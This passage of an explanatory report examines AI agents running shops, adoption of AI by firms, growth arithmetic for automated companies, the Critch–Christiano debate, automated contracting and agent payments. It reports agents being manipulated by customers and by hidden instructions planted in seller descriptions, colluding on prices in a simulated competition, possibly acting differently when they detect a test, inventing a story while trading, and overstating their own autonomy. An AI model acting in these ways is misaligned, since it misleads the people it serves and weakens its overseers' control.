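Pricing has improved most. Claudius went from selling at a loss to keeping a margin, although part of the fix was simply showing it what things had cost. Buying has improved less. Newer models chose the candles and tomatoes, which suggests that an agent can set a sensible price for goods that hardly anyone wants.

Progress on invented facts is harder to judge. Anthropic's second report describes nothing like the imaginary payment account, but in it Claudius accepted, without evidence, one employee's claim that a whole department had voted on a name for the AI boss. Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Luna's mistakes in 2026 are smaller. It keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the shop floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quotes.

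AI agents still have weak memory. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop but failed to apply it for months, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had to tell Luna to search its own records before it recommended dismissal. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so one that runs a business for months has to keep most of the history in notes and look up the right note without a reminder. Mistakes in the staff rota also closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web.

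Andon Labs' founders say they monitor every interaction, and the shop had only a handful of staff, yet the lateness continued for months before they stepped in. They may have waited on purpose to see what Luna would do. Even so, few owners would watch an ordinary business as closely as a research company watches its experiment.

Customers could still manipulate the models after they improved. In the second phase at Anthropic, employees still talked Claudius into bad deals, and one nearly got it to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January. American law has banned onion futures since 1958, but neither Claudius nor its AI boss objected, and a human colleague had to point out the ban. Anthropic suspects that much of this comes from training models to be helpful, which makes them behave like a friend rather than a trader. If so, developers could train a tougher model for business,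 which Anthropic hadn't tried. It's less clear that a tougher model would cope with the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where dozens of people kept inventing new tricks and needed only one to work.

### Doors that only a person may open

The remaining obstacles have little to do with how capable the model is. Andon Labs signed the lease for the San Francisco shop and legally employs its staff, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. People at the company reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker and carried it out. In July 2026 the Listen agent ran about 2,000 interviews, but people opened its advertising account, connected the payments and approved the spending. An agent that was better at interviewing would still have needed people for all three steps. The law requires a responsible person for some of these steps, while a bank or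 an owner prefers one for others.

How much Luna does without such help is disputed. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. The SFGate reporter thought that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. One of the shop's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. The post isn't strong evidence, since an agent's description of its own work can be as unreliable as the progress reports at HurumoAI. But the clerk sees only the shop floor and would miss most of the emails to suppliers.

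People can remove these obstacles quickly where the law allows it, and they have begun to. Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying for anything, so it always had to ask a person before buying. At the *Wall Street Journal* it needed approval at first and could later spend up to $80 at a time. Luna had a corporate card a few months afterwards, even though the newsroom trial had gone badly. Andon Labs wanted to find out what would happen and could afford to lose the money. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a service that gives agents email, banking and a phone so that they can run other people's companies. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and its first customers will show whether ordinary owners are as willing to risk their money.

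People also get used to AI-run businesses. Anthropic noticed that its employees had gradually stopped testing Claudius because an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem normal. This trust could make automation spread faster even if the agents performed no better.

### Why a simulated year is easier

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, and no model came close to that when it published the estimate.

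In a competitive version in the summer of 2026, three agents ran vending machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure can't be compared with the $63,000, because the agents were competing for the same customers. They also tried to fix prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

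In the simulation, every model faces the same year and Andon Labs can run it again, whereas a real shop has only one history, in which the weather, the location and a burst of press coverage all affect sales. But a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of, and nobody designing a vending machine test would have thought of the onion contract. It also leaves out the work of carrying stock to the shelf. An agent may also detect that it's in a simulation and behave differently. ZenML gives this as one reason Andon Labs now copies its real businesses into simulations and runs them forward from there.

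The real trials are biased in the other direction because they tend to use older models. Luna was still running on Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, when Opus 5 was available. A stronger model might do better, although changing the model at the café didn't bring in customers.

### The billion-dollar company with one employee

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted with 70% to 80% confidence that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026. None of the businesses in these trials came anywhere near that size.

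Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, is a more serious candidate. The *New York Times* reported in April 2026 that its founder had used AI for much of the work and expected $1.8 billion of sales that year, with his brother as the only other employee. Medvi doesn't strictly meet Amodei's forecast, which allowed only one employee and concerned a company's value rather than its yearly sales, but it came close enough to suggest that the forecast wasn't absurd.

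But a tiny payroll is a poor measure of automation, because a firm can cut its staff to one either by automating their work or by buying it from others. Medvi relies on other companies for its doctors and pharmacies, and those companies employ people. In a production web, the suppliers would have to be automated too. Medvi's founder also still makes the main decisions, so even a company that met Amodei's description exactly would use AI but be run by a person.

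### From a shop to a mine

Small shops provide little evidence about the heavy industries that a production web would need. A shopkeeper's mistakes are cheap and show up quickly. Mona's eggs cost a few dollars, and the baristas noticed at once. If an agent orders the wrong foundations for a power station, the error may stay hidden for a year and cost more than all AI-run shops combined have earned.

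The shops also leave the physical work to people. In a separate Andon Labs test, language models directed a robot through simple household tasks such as passing the butter. People completed the tasks 95% of the time and the best model 40%, according to *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026). Some models turned the robot in circles until they lost track of where it was. The test shows that skill at office work doesn't automatically carry over to physical tasks. The 40% doesn't predict how well automated mines would work, because the models tested are no longer the newest and a mining company would use purpose-built machines instead of a robot steered by a chatbot.

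In some ways heavy industry could suit an AI manager better than retail does. A copper mine sells a standard product at a published price to a few large buyers, so its manager wouldn't have to guess which products people will like or deal with members of the public trying to manipulate it. Large companies also have the kind of written procedures that helped Claudius most. The trials don't show whether these advantages outweigh the damage from mistakes, because no one has yet put an AI agent in charge of a mine.

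The trials also don't yet show how fast such a business could grow. New York and London got machines because Anthropic's staff there asked for them, and Andon Labs paid for the shop and the café. No AI-run business in these trials has paid for its own expansion out of profits, which the firms in a production web would have to do repeatedly.

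## How quickly automation could spread from firm to firm

Fully automated firms could come to dominate an economy without any of them growing, if existing companies hand their work to AI one department at a time or people found new companies with no staff. A few automated companies could also take customers from everyone else. Statisticians have good figures only for existing companies, and those figures mostly record whether a company uses AI at all, which is far from running without people.

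### How many companies use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December to early May, which matches the table.

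The Bureau has changed its question twice. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that until November 2025 it asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". On that question, the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. When the two series are joined in one chart, most of the sudden rise in late 2025 comes from the new question. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The first two surveys with that wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

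Large companies are well ahead, with about 41% of those with 250 or more employees using AI by early October, according to Willison's chart. But most users apply it narrowly. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 57% of the companies using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. It was least common in production, distribution and sourcing, the functions that would link a steelmaker to its suppliers in a production web. The paper also found that two-thirds of users employed AI only to help people with their existing tasks, and that AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms. Only about one in ten businesses answered the questionnaire, so the survey's percentages are less certain than they might seem from its 117,000 replies.

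Agent use is a better guide to full automation than chatbot use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents somewhere in the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure stayed at 22% at smaller companies. No more than 12% of respondents were scaling up agents in any single business function, and only 37% credited AI with any operating profit, about the same as the year before. McKinsey sells advice about AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

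Other surveys find much higher adoption than the Census Bureau's 25%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% worked at firms that used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) puts the figure at 86% among small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. The differences probably come from whom each survey reached and what counted as use. But almost all surveys that measure depth of use find it shallow. Nine in ten of the executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years, and 84% of the small businesses using AI had not changed their workforce because of it.

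Companies also tend to expect more job cuts than they make. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year, and about half that share now report that it did. This year, 39% expect AI to shrink their workforce.

### More code, but not much more software

AI has advanced furthest in programming, so programming offers the best check on whether faster work leads to more output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of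 changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software.

Most of the gain disappears at the steps that people still perform, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If the elasticity were zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If it were high, either could largely replace the other.

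A simplified version of their model shows how tight a limit 0.25 implies. Let *C* be the code that AI produces and *H* the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, both starting at 1. With equal weights, which are illustrative, output is

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%.

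The limit disappears if AI takes over the checking as well, since doubling both inputs doubles output. A firm that has automated most of its steps therefore stands to gain most from automating the last few, and it may see little financial benefit until it does. The 37% in McKinsey's survey could therefore mean either that AI isn't very useful to companies or that they haven't yet reached the steps that would be most profitable to automate. Demirer and colleagues also caution that their numbers may not apply to other industries.

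### Forty years of electric motors

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which still allows for enormous effects. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan says those effects arrive "over decades". A model that does well on a test still has to become a product, companies have to reorganise around the product, and regulators have to be satisfied that it's safe. Each step takes time, even when the model is excellent.

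*AI as Normal Technology* draws heavily on the history of factory electrification. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, which let owners lay out a factory in the order of the work, on a single storey. That arrangement took thirty years to become standard, according to the software company Cutover. Electricity did not supply three-quarters of manufacturing power until 1929, nearly half a century after Edison's first power station. The paper puts the wait for productivity gains at 40 years. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gains would arrive in about 2062.

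Most companies in the surveys have given AI to people whose jobs haven't otherwise changed, much as early factories replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and changed little else. According to McKinsey, the few companies that earn a lot from AI redesign the work around it. The best redesign may also keep people in the work. *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* likens developers who are set on replacing workers to the factory owners who first tried and failed to use electricity well. If the comparison is right, many companies would have no reason to automate fully, however long they had.

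Slow adoption would not make oversight easy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. "Slow" is also relative, and *Lab vs. Life* points out that before ChatGPT, most people would have thought a few decades was fast.

### Workers that a company can copy

The main reply to the comparison with electricity is that a sufficiently capable AI agent, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign the factory around itself. A company could bring in the agent like a remote employee, give it the manuals and a login, and let it work out how to connect itself to everything else. Once the agent had learned the job in one branch, the company could copy it to every other branch the same day.

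*What fully automated firms will look like* argues that a company could copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once. Copies of the chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. The only limit on the number of copies would be the computing power the company was willing to pay for.

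Copying agents would remove the years that companies spend hiring and training people, and software that installs itself would shorten the reorganisation. Neither would do much to shorten the other delays. A regulator who wants two years of safety data still has to wait two years, and a factory with the wrong layout still needs builders. Someone also has to decide to use the agent, and 20% of McKinsey's respondents already say that the running costs of AI have limited their use of it. The reply also depends on agents being as good as a company's best staff. The agents in the shop and café trials were not that good, and copying them would have spread mistakes such as Mona's egg orders to many firms.

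Automation would probably spread through office work faster than electricity did, but through heavy industry at about the same pace, at least until robots can rebuild the plants. The average company's delay may not matter much if slow companies lose their customers to faster ones.

### Companies that start without staff

New companies can automate without first replacing older systems. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms. Willison's chart shows slightly more use at employers with one to four staff than at those with five to nineteen, but this is weaker evidence about new firms because many tiny firms are old.

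The number of companies that open and close each year limits how fast new companies could replace existing ones. Suppose that 10% of firms close every year, the same number open, and every new one is fully automated. These figures are illustrative, though 10% is the right order of magnitude for the United States. After *n* years, the share of firms that people still run would be 0.9ⁿ. That share falls to half in about six and a half years and to a tenth in about 22.

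But new firms are small. If they accounted for 2% of output instead of 10%, and then grew no faster than other firms, it would take thirty-four years for half of output to change hands. And if only one new firm in ten were automated, automated firms would never exceed a tenth of the total unless they survived longer or grew faster than the others. New firms alone can't cause rapid change at anything like the usual rates.

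Automation might raise those rates. *What fully automated firms will look like* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An automated firm could copy itself, and the essay imagines a hundred copies of Elon Musk, each starting a company in a different industry with $100 million. Copying the founder would be cheap, but the hundred companies would still need $10 billion in total.

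New automated companies would also need customers. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, where AI has made it much easier to launch a product. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people haven't found them yet. Either way, established companies could keep nearly all of their business even if many new automated ones launched.

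Automation might produce a few giant firms rather than many new ones. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because it is often cheaper to organise work internally than to buy it on the market. If copying makes internal work very cheap, a successful automated firm could make its own parts instead of buying them from a newcomer. There is already a hint of this in McKinsey's survey, where 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some piece of software because coding agents could build it in-house. A few giant firms would be easier for a regulator to find than thousands of small ones, though perhaps harder to shut down.

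### The arithmetic of market share

Automated firms could also take over by growing faster than firms that people run. Let *A* be the output of automated firms, growing at a yearly rate *a*, and *H* the output of human-run firms, growing at a rate *h*:

A(t) = A₀ × e^(at) and H(t) = H₀ × e^(ht)

Dividing the first by the second gives

A(t) ÷ H(t) = (A₀ ÷ H₀) × e^((a − h)t)

The ratio of automated to human-run output therefore depends only on where it starts and on *a* − *h*, the growth gap. When automated firms have 1% of output the ratio is 1 to 99, and when they have half it is 1 to 1, so it has to grow 99-fold. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and the time this takes is

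years from 1% to 50% = 4.6 ÷ growth gap

Companies that convert to full automation shorten the wait. If a fraction *c* of human-run output converts each year, the ratio *R* changes at the rate

dR/dt = (growth gap + c) × R + c

The last column of the table assumes that 5% converts each year. All the gaps are illustrative.

| Growth gap | Yearly change in the ratio | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 50% with 5% converting |
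|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | × 1.05 | 48 | 92 | 11 |
| 0.5 | × 1.65 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

If automated firms are only slightly better than their rivals, nearly all of the spread comes from existing companies choosing to automate, because people still manage 99% of output and faster growth has only the automated 1% to build on. In that case the arguments about electricity matter a great deal, but they hardly matter if the ratio grows sevenfold every year. Automated firms could also buy their rivals, within the limits that company law and finance set.

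More than half of the time in each row passes before automated firms reach 10% of the economy. With a gap of 0.5, they would take almost five years to reach 10% and less than four and a half to go from 50% to 90%. An overseer who waited until they were a noticeable part of the economy would have used up much of the available time. Fully automated firms make up roughly none of the economy today, and starting from 0.01% would double the years they need to reach half.

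The Census figures give a rough idea of what these gaps mean. The ratio of companies that use AI to companies that don't rose from 0.21 to 0.33 between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, a gap of about 0.5. On that trend, half of American employers would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. The figures count companies rather than output, and a company qualifies even if it only uses a chatbot in its marketing department, so full automation would presumably take longer.

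Nothing in current experience suggests a growth gap as large as 0.5. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years. At that rate, automated firms would take about 1,700 years to grow from 1% to half of the economy. This isn't a forecast, because the executives are thinking of AI that assists their staff, not of competing firms that have no staff. But assuming a gap of 0.5 or 2 means relying on what future AI may be able to do.

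Two complications would slow the spread further. Automated firms may cut their prices as they grow, in which case their share of spending would rise more slowly than their share of output. If their output grew 0.5 faster but their prices fell 0.3 faster, their revenue would grow only 0.2 faster, and reaching half of all spending would take 23 years instead of nine. Competition is also often weak. A dominant company can stay inefficient for a long time, and some customers will pay extra to deal with a person.

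### Do firms that look after people lose?

For Critch's story to hold, automated firms must outgrow human-run ones, and firms that pursue growth for its own sake must outgrow those that still serve people. Christiano disputed the second claim in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He argued that a firm whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders can also automate fully, trade at high speed and reinvest its profits, so he couldn't see why it should fall behind or why its shareholders should lose everything.

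He offered a calculation. If the average saver in an economy saves 99% and somebody else saves only 95%, the less thrifty saver's share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Christiano didn't spell out what the percentages are percentages of. If people save out of income and everyone earns the same return, wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, and the saver keeps

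10,000^(−0.04 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.69

of the original share. Alternatively, people might consume 5% instead of 1% of their wealth each time the economy doubles. Growing 10,000-fold takes 13.3 doublings, which leaves

(0.95 ÷ 0.99)^13.3 ≈ 0.58

"About half" is a little too gloomy under both readings, and the correction helps his case.

The loss is slow relative to the economy's growth, but it may take few years if the economy grows fast. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 310 years at 3% a year, but only thirteen if the economy doubles every year. More importantly, people today save far less than 95%. Suppose, for illustration, that capital returns 70% a year, automated firms reinvest 99% of their income, and the human-run economy reinvests 30%. The gap between their growth rates is then 0.7 × 0.69, or about 0.48, and the automated firms' share rises from 1% to half in less than ten years. With a return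 of 5%, this would take more than 130 years.

Christiano answered that keeping people safe and living as well as they do now takes very little of the economy's output once the economy is large. If consumption takes 70% of output today, the same consumption would take 7% of an economy ten times the size. He added that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than his example requires. Critch agreed that the share is tiny in the long run but disagreed about the early years, when people's needs still take up much of the output.

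Critch's argument is mostly about saving time rather than money. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to carry on without them. It warns them that its decisions will suit them less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards never reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes agreement harder.

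According to Critch, the same pressure works between countries. A group within one of two rival cultures comes to care more about efficiency than about people. It makes its own side more productive, and the easiest way for the other side to keep up is to invest in the group or copy it. Each step is too small to bring the leaders together for talks. Critch also objected to treating an almost perfectly aligned AI system as if it were perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, whereas 1 stays at 1. That comparison assumes that small errors compound and that nobody corrects them.

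Christiano asked why the efficient group would be ahead in the first place. He saw no reason for efficient firms to cooperate across borders better than other firms, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose money. He also thought that an AI chief executive that keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants is plainly misaligned, and that the remedy is to build better AI, so part of the disagreement is about what "misaligned" means. Another commenter doubted that governments would stand by, since the great powers regulate companies and even invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction.

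Christiano's argument about saving is stronger than Critch's, but Critch has a point about speed that the savings example doesn't address. How much a meeting slows a firm depends on how fast everything else moves. Suppose a person takes one day to approve each project. If the project takes ten days, approval slows the firm by 9%. If AI can finish the project in a tenth of a day, the firm with approvals takes eleven times as long as the firm without them. But if the project is a factory that takes two years to build, waiting a day slows the firm by only about 0.1%. The pressure Critch describes should therefore be strong in trading, software and advertising, and weak in mining and construction, which his production web needs.

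### What would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would come from comparing firms in the same industry that do and don't require a person to approve AI decisions. The comparison would need to cover several years, because a brief advantage wouldn't tell us much. If dropping approvals raised a firm's output by 30% once and its growth then returned to normal, automated firms with 1% of the market would end up with about 1.3%. Critch's argument requires an advantage that keeps adding to growth, either because the extra profit pays for expansion or because each faster decision leads to the next.

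It would also help to know how much work a useful check takes. One reader of the exchange suspected that Critch and Christiano had different answers in mind. If a small team can check an AI chief executive in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, and competition keeps firms from doing the check. If a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the problem is the AI itself, as Christiano says.

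Boards' behaviour would also help test Critch's account. If he is right, a company should relax its approval rules soon after a rival does, even if its directors would prefer to keep them, and payments to shareholders should eventually shrink as the firms put everything into growth. His account becomes much less likely if companies keep their rules and lose little business, or if owners of highly automated firms can still take their money out whenever they like.

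Nobody collects these figures yet. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. A firm whose software signs every contract without human review would give the same answer as one whose owner used a chatbot to edit an email.

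## Negotiating, contracting and paying at machine speed

Suppose a steelmaker needs a gearbox for a conveyor. It has to find a supplier, agree on a price, sign a contract, approve the spending and pay. The supplier has to ship the gearbox, and the two companies may then argue about whether it works. AI agents can already do most of the steps before shipment, at least for small purchases. How much time that saves depends on how long the gearbox takes to make and move.

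### Finding a supplier

An agent can write to a hundred suppliers almost as easily as to one, so finding a supplier looks like an obvious job to automate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this in a simulated market. Up to 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers, and 300 more represented fictional businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched a directory, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid for one. Its score was what the order was worth to the customer minus the price, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing.

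When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score. Agents that had to search for themselves scored lower, and longer lists of results lowered their scores further. Going from three results to a hundred cut GPT-4o's score by 4% and Claude Sonnet 4's by 65%. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

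The agents also accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time instead of waiting to compare, so a supplier in such a market gains more from replying faster than from building a better gearbox. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although in the mildest case they report it was about 4.5 times.

When a business put fake awards or hidden instructions in its description, GPT-4o and two small open models often paid it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Every model in the test favoured the first offer, so that bias probably doesn't come from one developer's training. But all of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool and less likely to take the first offer.

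### Haggling over a broken bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking anyone for approval. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

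Anthropic also ran three practice copies of the market. In two of them, it gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

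The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else's, and of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A company with a poor purchasing agent could overpay in the same way for years. It would have a better chance of finding out than someone selling a single bicycle, but only if somebody compared its prices with those of other buyers.

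The traders in the trial were colleagues with little to lose and little reason to cheat. Even so, one agent invented a story about moving into a new home while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog. In a sale of industrial equipment, an invented detail like that could give the buyer grounds to sue.

### Who is bound when software agrees?

Two programs can already form a valid contract in most of the United States. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In the version published in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, Section 14 lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" or the terms they agreed on. The company's intention to make a contract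 comes from its decision to set up and use the software.

The Act is less useful when the software makes the mistake. A person who presses the wrong key while buying from an automated seller can sometimes cancel the purchase. If the seller's software makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake usually applies, which judges developed for people. Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". This is too strong for the making of contracts, but it fairly describes many questions about who pays when an agent makes something up.

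The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addresses some of these questions. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract only because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes the software's actions to whoever uses it to perform them, even if the result was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, softens this rule. Suppose the supplier's agent offers a $40,000 gearbox for $40. The steelmaker can't hold the supplier to that price if the supplier couldn't reasonably have expected the offer and the steelmaker knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This test would be easy to apply if a buyer at the steelmaker had read the offer and seen that the price was absurd. If only software read it, a court would have to decide what the steelmaker should have known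 about an exchange that none of its staff had seen.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly passed its resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote that December. But UNCITRAL's table of model law enactments (2026) had no column for this law in its September 2026 edition, which suggests that no country has enacted it. It may still spread, since more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted laws based on UNCITRAL's older texts on electronic commerce (UN Information Service, 2024). The Commonwealth also included automated contracting in a 2025 model law on digital trade (Cambridge International Law Journal).

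Slow enactment probably won't hold agents back much. In the United States at least, when a person checks a contract before it becomes binding, it's usually because the company wants the check, not because contract law requires it.

### Approving a rule instead of a purchase

Several payment systems now let a person set limits in advance instead of approving each purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", digitally signed instructions that define what an agent can do, under what conditions and within what limits, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. The steelmaker could sign one mandate for gearboxes under $50,000 from certified suppliers, and its agent could then buy dozens of them. The signature would prove that a person had approved the rule.

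In April 2026, Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. The major card networks have each launched schemes that adapt the existing card system to purchases by machines, according to OpenZeppelin (2026).

The x402 system, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed with the internet company Cloudflare, removes more of the usual steps. When an agent requests data from a website, the site replies with a price. The agent sends a signed payment in digital currency, and the site delivers the data. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* describes this as a single transaction, with no account, card or human approval. The owner can still limit the agent's spending by keeping little money in its wallet.

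The case for removing people is strong for very small payments. CryptoSlate estimates that each manual confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents if the person's time is worth $25 an hour, or about 4 to 14 seconds of attention. Confirming a one-cent purchase would therefore cost more than the purchase itself. Xu (2026) makes a similar point in *The Agent Economy* about card payments, which typically carry a minimum fee of 30 cents.

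Neither cost matters for a $40,000 gearbox. At $25 an hour, having someone check the order for a whole working day would cost half a percent of its price. The only serious drawback of approval is the wait. Instant payment is also less useful to the steelmaker than it might seem, because companies often choose to pay a month or two after delivery, which amounts to a free loan from the supplier.

### How much do agents actually spend?

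Reports of x402's size vary widely. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives a reported volume of $24 million for one 30-day period, of which only $3 million appeared on the blockchain. After the analytics company Artemis removed wash trades, in which people trade with themselves to inflate the figures, $1.6 million remained. These numbers are more credible because a16z crypto invests in this industry and would presumably have preferred larger ones. Medvi, the drug seller with two employees, expected to take in about ninety times that $1.6 million in an average month.

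Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million since May 2025 over 109.6 million transactions, or about 14 cents each. Visa has its own payment business to promote, but its total averages roughly $1 million a month, not far from Artemis's $1.6 million. CryptoSlate reports that the adjusted volume peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and then fell by 77%. Vaughn, writing for the news site Forkast, cites an Artemis estimate that about half of transactions are artificial.

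Little of the money seems to have bought goods like gearboxes. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* sorted the payments by type of seller and found mostly speculation in late 2025, much of it consistent with people creating joke currencies. In the first half of 2026, a single payment contract dominated. These figures show that the payment technology works at scale, but they provide almost no evidence about whether companies would trust agents with large purchases.

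They do bear on one part of Critch's story, in which automated firms switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. Analysts at Artemis and TRM Labs can study x402 payments on a public ledger, whereas a company's bank statements are closed to them. But TRM Labs could classify only the sellers it could identify. A regulator might see every payment between two wallets without knowing who owned them or what was bought.

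### Delivery and disputes

Both trials stop before the slowest steps, manufacturing and delivery. In Microsoft's simulation the deal ends when the customer pays, and in Anthropic's trial people carried their snowboards and ping-pong balls to the office. An agent can book a lorry for the gearbox and track it, but the lorry still has to make the journey. If the supplier has to make the gearbox first, the steelmaker also has to wait for metal, machine time and testing.

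Agents could handle some disputes quickly. Xu proposes that a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, should hold the buyer's money and release it when the seller proves that the work is complete. This could suit a calculation, because another program can check the answer. To find a hairline crack in a gearbox, however, a person or a machine has to inspect the metal. If either company distrusts the inspection, the case goes to an arbitrator or a court.

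Faster contracting could also create more work for the courts. The purchasing department in the earlier example went from 20 contracts a week to 2,000. If, for illustration, 1% of its contracts led to a dispute, it would go from one dispute every five weeks to 20 a week.

### The limit on the gain

The time that people and goods still take limits how much faster the whole purchase can get. If *p* is the share of the purchase that agents speed up and *s* is how many times faster they make it, then

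speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

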